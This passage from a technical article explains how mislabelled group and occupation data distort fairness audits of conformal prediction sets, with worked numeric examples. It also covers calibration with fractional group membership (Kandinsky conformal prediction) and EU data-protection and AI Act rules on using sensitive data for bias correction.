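The same formula applies to the set-size gap. It assumes that, within each true group, people with wrong group labels have the same average coverage or set size as people with correct labels. An auditor who knows u and v can divide the measured gap by (1 − u − v) to recover the true gap, but the standard error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − u − v).

The same rate of labeling error distorts results more for small groups. If a test set has 800 middle-aged and 100 older people, and annotators misjudge the age group of 5% of each, they put 40 middle-aged people in the older group and five older people in the middle-aged one. The recorded older group then has 135 members, about 30% of them middle-aged, and a 10-point gap in coverage between the two groups would be measured as about 7 points.

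Calibrating by group with wrong labels is riskier, because the method will pass an audit that uses the same labels. Suppose the easy group E and the hard group H from the theory section are now equally large, and 10% of the labels are again swapped at random.

| Calibration | Measured coverage, E | Measured coverage, H | True coverage, E | True coverage, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 96.5% | 83.5% | 98.2% | 81.8% |
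| By recorded group | 90% | 90% | 92.4% | 87.6% |

Separate thresholds reduce the true gap from 16.4 points to 4.7, but the audit shows no gap because the guarantee applies to the recorded groups.

### When wrong group labels create a gap

Labelling errors can also enlarge a coverage gap or create one if they are more common in cases that are hard to classify. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 95% coverage on 800 clear photographs and 70% on 200 unclear ones, which gives both groups 90% coverage overall. If annotators put half of the first group's unclear photographs in the second group and label all the others correctly, measured coverage becomes 92.2% for the first group and 88.2% for the second, a 4-point gap caused entirely by the labelling errors.

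*Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports wrong labels and poor-quality images in LFW and CelebA, two widely used collections of face photographs. These flaws distort measurements of bias when they occur at different rates in different groups.

FACET's Unknown category may have a similar effect. If annotators had marked all the obscure photographs in the example as Unknown, that category would have 70% coverage and both real groups 95%. The 25-point gap would reflect the quality of the photographs, not age. The category may also contain many older people. If a fifth of the 304 Unknown test images in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues show people over 65, the Older group of 91 is missing two-fifths of the older people in the test.

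Leaving out the Unknown age group reverses Gao and colleagues' finding that calibrating by age group doubled the set-size gap on FACET. Among the three groups with a known age, calibrating this way reduced the gap from 0.37 to 0.21 labels. Part of that reduction comes from smaller sets for older people, which may be due to chance. Leaving out Unknown changes the results of the human trials less, with maxROR staying at 51% for group-conditional sets and falling from 26% to 24% for pooled sets.

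### Wrong occupation labels

Conformal calibration guarantees coverage of the label in the data. If a share e of those labels is wrong, and sets contain a wrong recorded label with probability w, then:

measured coverage = (1 − e) × (coverage of the true label) + e × w

This assumes that the errors are unrelated to how hard a case is. With 5% wrong labels and w = 20%, measured coverage of 90% means that the sets contain the true label 93.7% of the time. The wrong labels have high nonconformity scores and raise the threshold, so everyone's sets are larger than necessary. In *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, Bat-Sheva Einbinder, Shai Feldman and colleagues found that coverage of the true label usually stays at or above the target when the errors scatter labels at random.

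Label errors that match the classifier's own mistakes make measured coverage higher than true coverage. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong because the data list surgeons as physicians, and the classifier makes the same mistake. If the prediction sets for these people always contain "physician" but only half contain "surgeon", measured coverage of 90% corresponds to true coverage of 87.5%.

Label errors threaten fairness comparisons mainly when error rates differ between groups. Suppose sets contain the true occupation 93% of the time for both women and men, but 6% of women's labels and 2% of men's are wrong. With w = 20%, measured coverage is 88.6% for women and 91.5% for men. This false gap of 2.9 points is about as large as the 2.7-point gap that Cresswell and colleagues measured on the biographies. Nobody has shown that error rates differ in this way, but a check of 20 biographies could not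 rule it out.

Calibrating by gender would then create a real inequality. To reach 90% measured coverage, women would need a higher threshold and men a lower one. If w stays at 20%, true coverage becomes 94.5% for women and 91.4% for men, and women get longer sets because of mistakes in their records.

Under class-conditional calibration, one or two extreme scores can set the threshold for a rare occupation. If those scores come from mislabelled biographies, the occupation appears in far too many people's prediction sets.

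In *Adaptive Conformal Classification with Noisy Labels*, Matteo Sesia, Rachel Wang and Xin Tong correct for label errors by adjusting the threshold using a model of how often one label is recorded as another. A developer has to know or estimate those rates, which usually requires a sample with carefully checked labels.

An easier first step is to reread the misses. In the example with 5% wrong labels and w = 20%, wrong labels cause 40% of recorded misses, so an auditor would soon notice them. With 2,000 test biographies, the auditor would have about 200 misses to reread. The auditor should also reread a random sample of the apparent successes, because a set can contain a wrong recorded label and omit the true one.

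### Calibrating with uncertain membership

Often the data don't include the group at all. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* handles this with fractional membership, which treats a person as, for example, 80% likely to be a woman. The steps are:

1. On data that do record the group, train a model to estimate the probability that someone belongs to each group, given their features and true label.
2. Give each group g an adjustable number β_g, and define the threshold for a person x and a candidate label y as:

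threshold(x, y) = Σ_g β_g × P(member of g | x, y)

3. Choose the numbers by quantile regression on the calibration data.
4. For a new person, compute a threshold for each candidate label and include the labels whose scores are within it.

Suppose β is 0.90 for women and 0.70 for men. Suppose also that the probability that a person with this biography is a woman is 0.8 if the person is a dentist and 0.3 if the person is a surgeon. The threshold is then 0.86 for "dentist" and 0.76 for "surgeon".

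The regression makes coverage equal the target when calibration cases are weighted by their probability of group membership. If the probabilities are correct and use all the information that determines the score, this weighted average matches the average over the group's real members. So even when nobody knows who those members are, their coverage is close to 90%.

The error bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. With 10,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, one term of the bound is 5 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population and 133 points for a group that makes up 2%. The bound is therefore uninformative for the smaller group, though actual coverage may be much better than it implies.

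In one experiment, the researchers predicted incomes from census data for 31 US states and hid each person's state from the predictor. The method had a smaller average coverage error across states than pooled calibration or a method that used the most cautious state's threshold for everyone. In a second experiment, the researchers used the method to classify online comments as toxic or not, with groups defined by each comment's label and the demographic attributes it mentioned. The method did best when each group had more than about 500 calibration comments, but class-conditional calibration did better with 250. The researchers did not estimate the race or gender of the person each prediction was about in either experiment.

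The proof assumes that the membership probabilities are known exactly, but the experiments used estimates from data with recorded groups. The method therefore still requires group labels for training, although it does not require asking each new person for their group.

Wrong group probabilities can completely hide a coverage gap. Suppose half of all people are women, and a tenth of biographies are unusual and have 60% coverage, while the rest have 93.3%. If women wrote 80% of the unusual ones, coverage is 88% for women and 92% for men. If a model gives everyone a 50% chance of being a woman, estimated coverage is 90% for both groups.

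Turning the probabilities into definite guesses brings back the problem of swapped labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names, pronouns and titles from biographies and trained a classifier to guess gender from the remaining text. On a sample balanced by gender, it was right 68.2% of the time. If its errors were unrelated to coverage, an audit using these guesses would measure a 10-point coverage gap between genders as 3.6 points.

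### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data on racial or ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Age and gender are not in this category, though the regulation's ordinary rules still cover them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter protection extends to data that indirectly reveal a sensitive attribute, so estimating race from names is unlikely to avoid the restriction.

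Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not suffice. High-risk systems include many recruitment and credit-scoring tools. The provider must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader permission that would also cover organisations using the systems and systems that are not high-risk. Because the 2024 wording may have changed, developers can check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on the earlier version.

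This exception suits an audit better than group-conditional calibration by race. An audit needs the sensitive data only for a limited time, but setting a separate threshold for each race requires knowing every new person's race for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data. Label-clustered calibration avoids this problem because it needs group labels only to test the result.
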